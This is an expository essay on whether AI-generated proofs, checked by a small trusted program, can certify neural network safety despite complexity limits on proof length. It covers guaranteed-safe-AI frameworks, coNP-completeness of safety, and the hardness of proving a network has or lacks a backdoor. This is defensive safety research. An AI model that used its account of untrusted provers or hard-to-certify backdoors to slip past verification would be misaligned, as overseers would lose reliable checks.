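# Can AI-Found Proofs Get Around the Limits on Proof Length for Neural Network Safety?

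## The proposal: an AI finds the safety proof, a simple program checks it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system does what its designers specified. Engineers have long applied it to chip designs and critical software. For a neural network, the aim is to prove that its behaviour has some property on every input in a given range, including inputs nobody has tried, which testing cannot do. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, and that users found ways past its safety precautions within a day.

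Proofs about software have always been expensive, because few people can write them and the work is slow. Several AI safety researchers therefore propose having an AI write them. Nobody would need to trust the AI, because a small, well-understood program would check each proof and reject any faulty ones. The plan relies on the fact that checking a proof is usually far easier than finding it. It also requires the proof to be short enough to write down and read, a condition that gets much less attention.

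### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network computes its output in layers. In a ReLU network, each unit (or neuron) takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" otherwise. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, use a toy example with two inputs, three ReLUs and all constants equal to zero:

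- a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- b = ReLU(−2a)
- c = ReLU(a)
- output y = b + 2c

On the input (2, 1), a is 1, b is ReLU(−2) = 0, c is 1, and the output is 2.

A safety property is a statement that for every input in a given set, the network's output stays in an allowed set. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, write it as ∀x. x ∈ P ⟹ f(x) ∉ Q, where f is the network, P is the set of inputs and Q is the set of forbidden outputs. In the toy example, P contains the inputs with x₁ and x₂ both between 1 and 2, and Q contains the outputs of −1 or less. The property holds because neither b nor c can be negative and y adds them with positive weights, so y is never below 0. This is a complete proof, and it covers infinitely many inputs.

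Suppose the specification also required y to stay at or below 1. The input (2, 1) would break that requirement, since the output there is 2. This counterexample is a short proof that the network is unsafe, because anyone can confirm it by running the network once.

Safety has no such one-line witness in general, so the standard method is to split the proof into cases. Each case fixes which ReLUs are on and which are off, which makes the network a linear function that is easy to bound. In the toy network, if x₁ is less than x₂, then a is off and y = 0. Otherwise a is on and y = 2(x₁ − x₂). Doubling the inequality x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 gives y ≥ 0, which contradicts y ≤ −1. The multipliers that produce the contradiction are the whole certificate for that case, and a program can check them by arithmetic. A tree of cases with a bound for each is called a branch-and-bound proof. The number of cases can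 be a problem, since three ReLUs have up to 8 on/off patterns and m ReLUs have up to 2^m. Good verifiers avoid most splits by showing early that a neuron can only be on, or only off, but Isac and colleagues note that the tree may still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of designs with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. One of their examples is screening orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxic chemicals, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease.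 The system must show that the risk from each sequence is below a conservative bound.

The toy property above needs no world model because it constrains only the network's output. Most properties people care about concern what happens after that output, and for those the guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues treat accurate models and adequate specifications as serious unsolved problems. These are separate from the problem of proof, because even with a perfect model and specification, someone would still have to produce the proof.

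The framework grades verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. The levels up to 7 are forms of testing, from ad hoc trials to automated searches that would cover every input if they ran forever. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much of the space of possibilities it has left uncovered. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Formal proof is the level 9 case where that bound is zero relative to the world model. Level 10 also requires the proof to be concise enough for humans to read, understand and check.

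In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues drop that last requirement for formal proofs. A checker takes only a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people need to understand the checker but don't have to read the system or its proof. This is reasonable for human readers. But the scale includes proof length only at level 10, as a matter of human comprehension, and the checker also has to read the proof, which can be too long for any computer.

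### Verification as a search problem

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the most direct case for AI provers, calling formal verification "fundamentally a search problem". A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with the length allowed. Checking whether a string is a valid proof is easy by comparison. Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, has a checker written in 300 lines of Python that runs in time proportional to the proof's length.

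AI had already done well at searches of this kind when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote. DeepMind's AlphaZero had mastered Go and chess, where the possible continuations multiply in the same way, and the share of Metamath theorems that AI systems could prove unaided had risen from 56.5% in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022. They expected AI to overtake people at proving theorems, and later progress has supported this forecast. Kang and Kim (2026) report in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that OpenAI released more than seven hundred AI-generated manuscripts of mathematical proofs in October 2026, many with versions in the machine-checkable language Lean.

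The second half of the case concerns trust. However intelligent an AI becomes, it cannot prove a false theorem, so the proof is good evidence even if the AI that wrote it is hostile. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write both the code and the proof but never the checker, and would keep the specification in human hands. (They expect the systems eventually deployed to be conventional programs that carry their own proofs, since the insides of neural networks look too messy to verify.)

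Researchers who verify neural networks have arrived at the same division of labour because their own tools have bugs. A verifier is a large program tuned for speed, and rounding errors in its floating-point arithmetic can make a wrong verdict look right. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) proposes a relatively simple external checker, so that only the checker needs to be verified. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) takes the same approach, using exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers, so the solver doesn't have to be trusted.

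The prover is whatever produces the proof, here usually an AI that need not be trusted. The checker is the small trusted program that accepts or rejects a proof, in time polynomial in the combined length of the statement and proof. The rules it enforces make up a proof system. A proof system is sound if only true statements have accepted proofs, and complete if every true statement has one. Dalrymple and colleagues' "verifier" includes both the prover and the checker. A conventional network verifier that outputs proofs counts as a prover.

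The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme now focuses on open-source verification tools and cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), its director, Ammann, attributes the shift to faster AI progress than expected and dimmer prospects for an international agreement on such safeguards, and says the programme will close at the end of 2027.

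### A proof exists, but of what length?

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a safe system must have a proof of its safety. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems. A model of a set of axioms is any mathematical structure in which the axioms hold. By the completeness theorem, any statement true in all models of the axioms can be proved from them, so if a safety property has no proof, it fails in some model.

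If the axioms describe infinite objects, that model might be an exotic structure unrelated to the real system. But a computer has a finite number of states, so axioms can list every state and what follows it. Every model of those axioms is then a copy of the machine, and a failure in the model is a failure of the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that a safety property without a proof can be violated, that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find out how, and that humanity therefore needs technology for which a safety proof exists.

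The logic is correct, and for a finite system it hardly needs Gödel. Let each input of the toy network take only the values 1 and 2, so that one bit describes it. This table is then a proof of safety:

| x₁ | x₂ | a | y | Is y above −1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The checker confirms that no input is missing and recomputes each row. Any network with a finite set of inputs has such a table. As expected from the completeness argument, either every row is fine and the table proves safety, or some row is a counterexample.

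The table has four rows for two bits of input and 2^n rows for n bits. At 64 bits it has about 1.8 × 10^19 rows, and a checker that handled a billion rows a second would need about 585 years. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so the table for a network that reads such images would have about 10^236 rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real-valued inputs need a different list, with one case for each on/off pattern of the ReLUs, but that list can also be exponentially long.

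So the completeness argument establishes that a proof exists but puts no useful limit on its length. This matters for the conclusion Tegmark and Omohundro want, which is that a system has either a proof of safety or a flaw. A developer needs a proof that somebody can write down, and some safe systems might not have one. An attacker could search such a system forever without finding a flaw, but a regulator who insisted on seeing a proof would still have to reject it.

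The table gives only an upper limit on the length of proof needed. The toy network has a proof two facts long, which would still work if each input had a million possible values. To ask whether other safe networks have similarly short proofs, we need to distinguish two kinds of computational work.

Proof search, the work of finding an accepted proof, is a separate burden from proof length, the size of the shortest accepted proof of the statement in a given proof system. Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the difference with a calculation. If a proof of length 2n splits into two independent halves, a prover can search for each half separately and face about 2^n + 2^n candidates instead of 2^(2n). For n = 20, that is roughly two million candidates instead of a trillion, but the finished proof is still 40 symbols long.

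Using a more capable prover doesn't help either. Kang and Kim consider a checker that receives candidate answers from a statistical proposer, such as an AI model. They prove that a better proposer changes which candidates arrive first, but not which questions have an answer the checker can confirm. Their theorem deals with programs in general, for which no method can decide safety in every case. For a finite network, exhaustive checking would eventually give an answer, but the same reasoning applies to proof length, because the statement and the checker together determine which strings count as proofs and therefore how long the shortest one is.

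A prover may also output a longer proof than necessary, and a better prover does help with that. Isac and colleagues describe the proofs that current network verifiers produce as extremely large, and their best method for removing unneeded steps made these proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average. Such trimming can bring a proof closer to the length of the shortest one, but never below it.

In complexity theory, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers all have short proofs that can be checked quickly. "Short" means no longer than some fixed polynomial in the size of the question, such as its square or cube, and "quickly" means in polynomial time. "Does this network have a counterexample?" is in NP because the counterexample is the proof. coNP is the class of questions whose "no" answers all have such proofs. "Is this network safe on all inputs?" is in coNP because a counterexample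 proves the "no". Neither definition guarantees that a safe network has a short proof of safety. If NP and coNP are different, then for any fixed set of efficiently checkable proof rules, some safe networks have no short proof of safety for an AI to find, however capable it is.

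## What NP ≠ coNP implies for proofs that a network is safe

A small ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle so that the network is unsafe exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Proving the network safe then means proving that the puzzle has no solution, and there may be no short proof of that.

### From a formula to a network

A Boolean formula combines variables that can each be true or false. It is satisfiable if some choice of truth values makes the whole formula true. Take three variables u, v and w, and four conditions:

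- u or v
- if u, then w
- if v, then w
- not w

Together they are unsatisfiable, because w has to be false, so u and v have to be false, and then "u or v" fails. Without "not w", the formula is satisfiable, for example with u and w true and v false. Each condition is a clause, meaning an "or" of variables and negated variables ("if u, then w" is the same as "not u, or w"). 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula is satisfiable when its clauses have at most three terms each.

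Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give a recipe that turns any such formula into a network with one hidden layer. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For the four clauses above, its output is

y = |u − ½| + |v − ½| + |w − ½| − ReLU(1 − u − v) − ReLU(u − w) − ReLU(v − w) − ReLU(w)

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), so the hidden layer has ten ReLUs. Each absolute value reaches its maximum of ½ only when the corresponding network input is exactly 0 or 1. Each of the other terms is a penalty for breaking one clause. For example, ReLU(u − w) is 1 if u is true and w is false, and 0 for the other truth values. The safety property is that y stays below 1½ for all inputs between 0 and 1.

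| u | v | w | y without the clause "not w" | y with all four clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1½ | ½ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1½ | ½ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −½ | −½ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1½ | ½ |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | −½ |

Without "not w", the output reaches 1½ at the three satisfying assignments, each of which is a counterexample to safety. The bottom row shows why the network needs the absolute values. With every input at ½, the penalties for the first three clauses are zero, although ½ is not a truth value. The absolute values are also zero, which keeps the output well below the threshold.

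The table covers only nine inputs, but a short argument covers the general case. With n variables, the absolute values add up to at most n/2, and they reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The penalties can only lower the output, so y reaches n/2 exactly when the input is a satisfying assignment. The network is therefore unsafe exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For a formula with m clauses, the network has 2n + m ReLUs, so it is about as large as the formula, and a simple program can write it down quickly.

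When the formula is unsatisfiable, the network is safe by a full unit, so the difficulty doesn't come from outputs that barely miss the threshold. Rounding each coordinate of any input to 0 or 1 gives an input that breaks some clause and incurs a penalty of 1. The penalty at the original input can be smaller by at most the total distance the coordinates moved, and the absolute values there are lower by at least that distance. So y never rises above n/2 − 1.

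### Why safety is coNP-complete

3SAT is NP-complete, which means it belongs to NP and a program can translate any other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved this in the early 1970s. The recipe above translates 3SAT into the question of whether a network has a counterexample, so that question is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

That question also has to belong to NP, which needs an argument because the inputs are real numbers, and a counterexample with endless digits would not be a short proof. Sälzer and Lange fix which ReLUs are on and which are off at the counterexample. The network is then linear, so the counterexamples with that on/off pattern are the solutions of a system of linear inequalities with rational coefficients. If such a system has a solution, it has one with a polynomial number of digits. Deciding whether a counterexample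 exists is therefore NP-complete, and safety is coNP-complete, meaning that it belongs to coNP and every problem in coNP translates into it.

Katz and colleagues had announced the NP-completeness result in *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver for ReLU networks and tested it on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The claim was right, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the proof. The proof did not limit how many digits a counterexample could have, and its method of forcing inputs close to 0 or 1 did not work. With a tolerance of 0.1, the test was ReLU(0.1 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.9), which should be small only near 0 and 1 but is also zero at x = 0.2.

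Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even when every weight and constant is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that it is also hard when the inputs are not limited to a region. They start from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights, and build a network whose output is the sum of weight × |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges. The output is positive somewhere exactly when the nodes can be divided into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. Deciding whether such a division exists is NP-complete. Multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so if a counterexample exists anywhere, another exists as close to zero as one likes. A robustness check, which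 covers only a small region around one image, is therefore as hard in the worst case as a check of all inputs.

### Short proofs for every safe network would make NP equal coNP

Cook and Robert Reckhow connected these classes to proof length in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (1979). They wrote about formulas that are true under every assignment, but the same argument applies to networks.

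A proof system is polynomially bounded if every true statement of size s has a proof no longer than some fixed polynomial in s, such as s³. Here the statement consists of the network and its safety property, and its size s includes every digit of the weights. Suppose some sound and complete proof system for network safety were polynomially bounded.

1. Every safe network would have a short proof that the checker accepts in polynomial time, and no unsafe network would have one. That is the definition of NP, so "is this network safe?" would be in NP.
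2. Every problem in coNP translates into a question about network safety. A short proof that the translated network is safe would also prove the original "yes" answer, so every problem in coNP would be in NP.
3. Exchanging "yes" and "no" turns this into the statement that every problem in NP is in coNP. The two classes would be equal.

So if NP ≠ coNP, no such proof system exists. The converse holds too. If NP = coNP, then safety is in NP, and the short proofs that this guarantees make up a polynomially bounded proof system. (An AI might still need exponential time to find them.)

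The argument covers any proof rules that a checker can enforce in polynomial time, including those of Lean or any standard foundation for mathematics. Rules that are sound but incomplete are no better, because they leave some safe networks with no proof at all.

If NP ≠ coNP, then for any polynomial in network size, infinitely many safe networks need proofs longer than the polynomial allows. If only finitely many did, adding a large enough constant to the polynomial would give a bound that covers every safe network, which NP ≠ coNP rules out. One can therefore choose a safe network whose shortest proof is longer than s, a larger one whose shortest proof is longer than s², and so on, where s is the size of the network being chosen. This gives an infinite sequence of safe networks whose shortest proofs outgrow every polynomial.

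### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that not all safe networks are easy by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that they are. It doesn't identify a hard network or give a developer a way to tell whether a particular network is hard. The four-clause network, for example, is easy. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so the network's penalties add up to at least (1 − u − v) + (u − w) + (v − w) + w, which is 1 − w. They also add up to at least w, because of the last clause. Either w or 1 − w is at least ½, so y is at most 1 for every input, and the proof needs no case splitting. Larger networks may have similar shortcuts, but whether trained networks do is an empirical question that a theorem about the worst case cannot settle.

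NP ≠ coNP also does not imply that proofs grow exponentially. A proof length of s raised to the power log₂ log₂ log₂ s would outgrow every polynomial, yet the exponent stays below 3 until s reaches 2^256, far more digits than any computer could store. Growth that slow would satisfy the theorem but hardly matter in practice. Froese and colleagues derive exponential lower bounds for a related problem, but these bounds concern running time rather than proof length, and they depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that solving 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables.

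The theorem has no consequences for any one network. It describes what happens as networks grow without limit, so every safe network of up to a trillion parameters could still have a proof of manageable length. An argument that an existing system is too complex to have a usable safety proof needs evidence about that system.

The theorem is that every proof system has safe networks without short proofs in that system. Which networks these are depends on the system, because every safe network has a short proof in some sound system. We can build one by taking any sound proof system and adding the axiom "this network is safe", which gives the network a one-line safety proof. The new system is still sound because the axiom is true, and proofs can still be checked quickly because checking the use of the axiom only requires comparing the network with the one in the axiom.

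This is cheating, since nobody should accept the axiom without already having a reason to believe the network is safe. But it shows that how hard a network is to prove safe depends on which rules people have grounds to trust. The trick also works for an infinite family of safe networks if a quick test recognises them, because a checker can include the test and accept every member without further proof. The theorem then applies to the enlarged system, which has its own hard networks outside the family. The problem of optimal proof systems is whether one system could do as well as all the others, up to a polynomial increase in proof length.

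### Security properties

The property discussed so far is that the output stays within bounds for every input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that three other properties of the same logical form are also coNP-complete for ReLU networks: that the output does not depend on a secret part of the input, that a risk score never falls when a given risk factor rises, and that changing a protected attribute never changes the classification. The same limit on proof length therefore applies to them.

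A network with a backdoor behaves normally until its input carries a trigger, such as a small patch of particular pixel values, and then it outputs a class that the attacker chose. The network has a backdoor if *there is* a trigger that works on *every* input. Wurm proves that deciding this is complete for a class called Σ₂ᴾ when the trigger's values come from a finite list, as pixel values do. Σ₂ᴾ belongs to the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes in which each level allows one more switch between "there is" and "for every". NP and coNP are on the first level, and Σ₂ᴾ is on the second.

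The proof again starts from a formula. Wurm builds a network that counts how many of the formula's clauses an assignment satisfies, and shows that an input with values other than 0 and 1 never scores higher than the assignment it rounds to. The trigger sets some of the variables and the rest of the image sets the others. The network outputs the attacker's class whenever at least one clause fails, so a trigger works on every image exactly when its settings leave the formula unsatisfiable.

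When a network is unsafe in the ordinary sense, a counterexample is a short proof of that. To prove that a network has a backdoor, one has to present the trigger and also prove that it works on every input, which is as hard as proving safety. To prove that it has no backdoor, one has to show that every possible trigger fails on some input, and the obvious proof lists a failing input for each trigger. If NP ≠ coNP, neither kind of statement has a polynomially bounded proof system. If NP = coNP, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to NP and both kinds have short proofs, so the existence of short proofs depends on the same condition as it does for ordinary safety.

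Faults in the weights are worse. Radiation or an attacker can alter stored weights, and analogue chips never reproduce them exactly, so one may want a proof that a network stays safe under every small error. The unknown weights then multiply unknown values inside the network, and the conditions to check are no longer linear. Wurm shows that finding a fault that leads to a forbidden output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers. This holds even for networks without ReLUs and for tiny errors, provided that two connections can share one stored weight. The argument that some counterexample always has few digits relied on linearity, so even an unsafe network may lack a short proof here, and no known argument shows that NP = coNP would supply one. (Random noise in the weights raises a different question, about how typical the hard cases are.)

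### Numbers with a fixed number of digits

Computers run networks on numbers of limited precision, often 8, 16 or 32 bits, so the number of possible inputs is finite. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that finding a counterexample is still NP-complete in this setting and deciding safety is still coNP-complete. Networks that encode formulas need only simple constants such as ½ and 1, which any reasonable number format stores exactly, and for n clauses they need only about log₂ n bits for the whole-number part.

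The problem becomes harder when the precision is a separate number written in binary and the property can also refer to individual bits. A precision of one million bits takes only 20 binary digits to write down, so a single input value can be exponentially longer than the question, and a counterexample is then no longer a short proof. For fixed-point numbers, Alsmann and colleagues show that this version is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Every safe case would then have a short proof only if NP = PSPACE, which is an even stronger condition than NP = coNP. But nobody runs networks at a precision of a million bits, so the coNP result is the relevant one in practice.

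### Networks that run in a loop

A controller in a robot or an aircraft runs many times, and each output affects its later inputs. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a simple case: a fixed ReLU network with at most four neurons per layer takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four new ones, which become its next input. The system is unsafe if some starting point in a given region leads to a forbidden state within the allowed number of steps.

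Such a loop can simulate any computer program. Two of the four numbers store the program's memory as a string of digits in base 4, using only the digits 1 and 3. Numbers that start with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and numbers that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. The gap between these ranges matters because a ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot jump from one answer to another at a single point. The third number is scratch space. The fourth detects starting points that do not represent a valid memory. For example, if the first number starts at ⅛, its leading digit is 0, and the fourth number rises to at least ½ and never falls again. The fourth number is zero in every forbidden state, so an invalid starting point cannot produce a false alarm.

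How hard it is to verify the loop depends on whether the number of steps is written in unary or binary. A limit of one million takes a million marks in unary and 20 digits in binary. NEXP is like NP but allows proofs of exponential length and exponential time to check them, and coNEXP is the corresponding class for "no" answers.

| Limit on the number of steps | Reaching a forbidden state | Staying safe | Short proofs for all safe loops? |
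|---|---|---|---|
| In unary | NP-complete | coNP-complete | Only if NP = coNP |
| In binary | NEXP-complete | coNEXP-complete | No |
| No limit | Undecidable | Undecidable | No, and some have no proof of any length |

The "no" for binary limits does not depend on NP ≠ coNP. Suppose that safe loops of this kind had a polynomially bounded proof system. Their safety would then be in NP, and since every problem in coNEXP translates into it, all of coNEXP would be in NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" answers, all of NEXP would be in coNP. Since NEXP contains NP, NP would be inside coNP, which makes the two equal. NEXP would then be inside NP, which contradicts the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem, a 1970s result that implies NEXP contains problems outside NP. So in any proof system, no polynomial bounds the length of the proofs needed for all safe loops of this kind.

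For loops, the same reasoning gives a much stronger bound than any available for a single pass through a network. For each proof system, there is a fixed ε > 0 such that infinitely many safe loops need proofs longer than 2^(s^ε), where s is the size of the statement.

With no limit on the number of steps, the loop can run a program forever, so proving safety can require proving that the program never halts. With a complete proof system, we could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching for a proof that it never halts, until one of the two succeeded. Alan Turing showed that no method can decide this for every program, so no such proof system exists. Kang and Kim describe the same obstacle for software in general.

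These results are less alarming for real controllers than they sound. A controller that acts ten times a second takes about 315 million steps in a year. That number has only 29 binary digits, so a proof whose length is polynomial in the number of steps could still be exponential in the number of digits. Much of the extra length therefore comes from the length of the run. Bournez and colleagues also note that if the run starts from a single known state instead of a region, the version of the problem with a binary limit falls to EXPTIME, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in exponential time. The argument above no longer works in that case.

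The construction also needs exact arithmetic, with room for about as many digits as the program reads. A controller that stores four 32-bit numbers has at most 2^128 states, so its safety is decidable. A list of all the states it can reach would be a proof, though it might be too long to write down. More generally, if the precision is at most polynomial in the size of the question, a computer can check the loop in polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE and the unconditional bound does not apply. Bournez and colleagues note that their networks stretch distances by a factor of four whenever they read a digit. They expect loops that never stretch distances to be easier to verify, but have not proved it.

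## How secure is the assumption that NP ≠ coNP?

The limits on proof length for a single pass through a network all depend on NP ≠ coNP, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. In the autumn of 2026, however, AI models settled several old conjectures in complexity theory, and one that the field had relied on for more than 25 years was false.

### Three possible worlds

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. It lies inside both NP and coNP, because anyone can check a yes or a no by rerunning the program. That leaves three possibilities.

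| | Does every safe network have a short proof? | Can a program always find one in polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|
| P = NP | Yes | Yes |
| P ≠ NP, but NP = coNP | Yes | No |
| NP ≠ coNP | No | No |

If P = NP, one fast program could decide whether any network is safe, and the record of its run would be the proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls an old joke about this in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. When the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems in 2000, the joke was that a proof of P = NP would earn all seven prizes, since it would let you find the proofs of the other six. (Their formal proofs would have to be reasonably short.)

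An AI prover would matter most if NP = coNP but P ≠ NP. Every safe network would then have a proof of polynomial length, but no polynomial-time method would find all of them. An AI that runs in polynomial time would therefore fail on some networks, but it might find proofs for the ones people want to use. NP = coNP also means that some sound, polynomially bounded proof system exists, but a proof of the equality might not identify that system or give anyone a reason to trust its rules.

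If NP ≠ coNP, every proof system leaves some safe networks without short proofs, and on those a better prover has nothing to find.

A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out only the first world. It would show that no fast algorithm finds a counterexample whenever one exists, but it would not show how long a proof of safety has to be. Factoring illustrates the difference. Suppose we ask whether a large number has a prime factor below some bound. The full list of its prime factors proves the answer either way, because a checker can quickly multiply them together and confirm that each is prime. Both answers therefore have short proofs, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors on an ordinary computer.

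There is also a formal obstacle to deriving NP ≠ coNP from P ≠ NP. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described an imaginary setting where all programs can consult the same source of instant answers, and where P ≠ NP but NP = coNP. An argument that works equally well with such a source therefore cannot show that P ≠ NP implies NP ≠ coNP. It is easy to prove that NP ≠ coNP implies P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of a fast program shows that NP = coNP.

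### What else would collapse

NP = coNP would shorten proofs of many statements besides safety, because the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to NP. For example, a proof that a network has a backdoor could consist of the trigger and a short proof that it works on every input. For statements that switch more often between "there is" and "for every", each repetition of this step removes one switch.

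If NP equaled coNP, a chip designer, for instance, could give a short proof that no smaller circuit does the same job. The obvious proof today lists, for every smaller circuit, an input on which it differs from the designer's circuit. The larger classes NEXP and coNEXP, the versions of NP and coNP with exponentially long proofs, would also be equal.

Theorists find a collapse on this scale implausible, which is a large part of the case for NP ≠ coNP, but it wouldn't be a contradiction. NP = coNP would also disrupt everyday life less than P = NP would, because encryption depends on secrets being hard to find, and they could remain so even if every true statement of this kind had a short proof.

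### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments, but 3SAT can be solved without trying them all. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method that takes about 1.618^n steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that such improvements have a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

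In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both labs supplied proofs checked in Lean. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), another of Fortnow's posts, gives OpenAI's bound. The algorithm handles k-CNF formulas, in which every clause has at most k terms, and for any fixed k its running time is

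(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where m is the number of clauses. The O(...) hides constant factors. The exponent is n divided by √log n / log log n, which grows without limit, so the running time eventually drops below 2^(cn) for every c > 0. It grows very slowly, however. With natural logarithms and no hidden constant, the divisor is only about 1.5 when n is a billion.

The algorithm counts satisfying assignments, and a formula is unsatisfiable when the count is zero. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the main idea with two clauses, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both. If the clauses had no variable in common, one could multiply their separate solution counts, but they share x₂.

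So the algorithm changes the problem gradually. In the second clause it replaces x₂ by (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, where T is a number it can choose. It writes each clause as a polynomial that is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails, multiplies the polynomials, and adds up the results over all assignments. The total comes to 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause mentions only x₃, so the problem splits, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope of the line is −2, and following it back to T = 0 gives the true count, 5. Larger formulas give curves instead of lines, and most of the work goes into finding values of T at which the formula nearly splits and computing enough slopes there to reconstruct the curve. (OpenAI gets its best bound from a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.)

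Many published lower bounds assumed ETH, including the exponential bounds on running time by Froese and colleagues. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most such bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the 1990 conjecture that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis, because their exponent is smaller than n only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

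### A run of the algorithm is a proof

ETH was about the time needed to solve formulas, but its refutation also limits how long proofs have to be. The new algorithms use no randomness and always give the right count. If we run OpenAI's algorithm on an unsatisfiable k-CNF formula and record the computer's memory after every step, a checker can confirm that the record starts with the formula, that each step follows from the one before, and that the final count is zero.

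This is a sound and complete proof system for unsatisfiable k-CNF formulas. The algorithm needs only polynomial memory, so the record of its steps is at most a polynomial factor longer than its running time. Every unsatisfiable k-CNF formula therefore has a proof of length 2^O(n log log n / √log n), times a polynomial in the size of the formula.

So no limit of the form 2^(cn), with a fixed c > 0, can hold for k-CNF formulas across all proof systems. In 2016 Marco Carmosino and colleagues proposed a hypothesis under which no proof system could keep proofs below, say, 2^(0.99n) for every clause length k, but it has since been shown to be false. Individual proof systems may still need exponential length, because it may not be possible to express the algorithm's calculations briefly using their rules.

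The new algorithms don't affect the superpolynomial limit that follows from NP ≠ coNP. The true limit could be much higher than "superpolynomial" suggests, since the algorithms are consistent with worst-case proof lengths of 2^(n^0.99).

Brunner and colleagues list weaker hypotheses to use if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is also false. Satisfiability might take time 2^(L^β) for some smaller fixed β, quasi-polynomial time 2^((log L)^c) for some constant c, or, at the extreme, polynomial time. Since a run of the algorithm is a proof, each faster algorithm would also shorten the longest proofs needed. Only a polynomial-time algorithm would establish NP = coNP in this way. But NP = coNP could also be true without any fast algorithm, if short proofs exist and are hard to find, so even a proof of the Satisfiability Hypothesis would not settle whether NP = coNP.

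### How large a formula has to be

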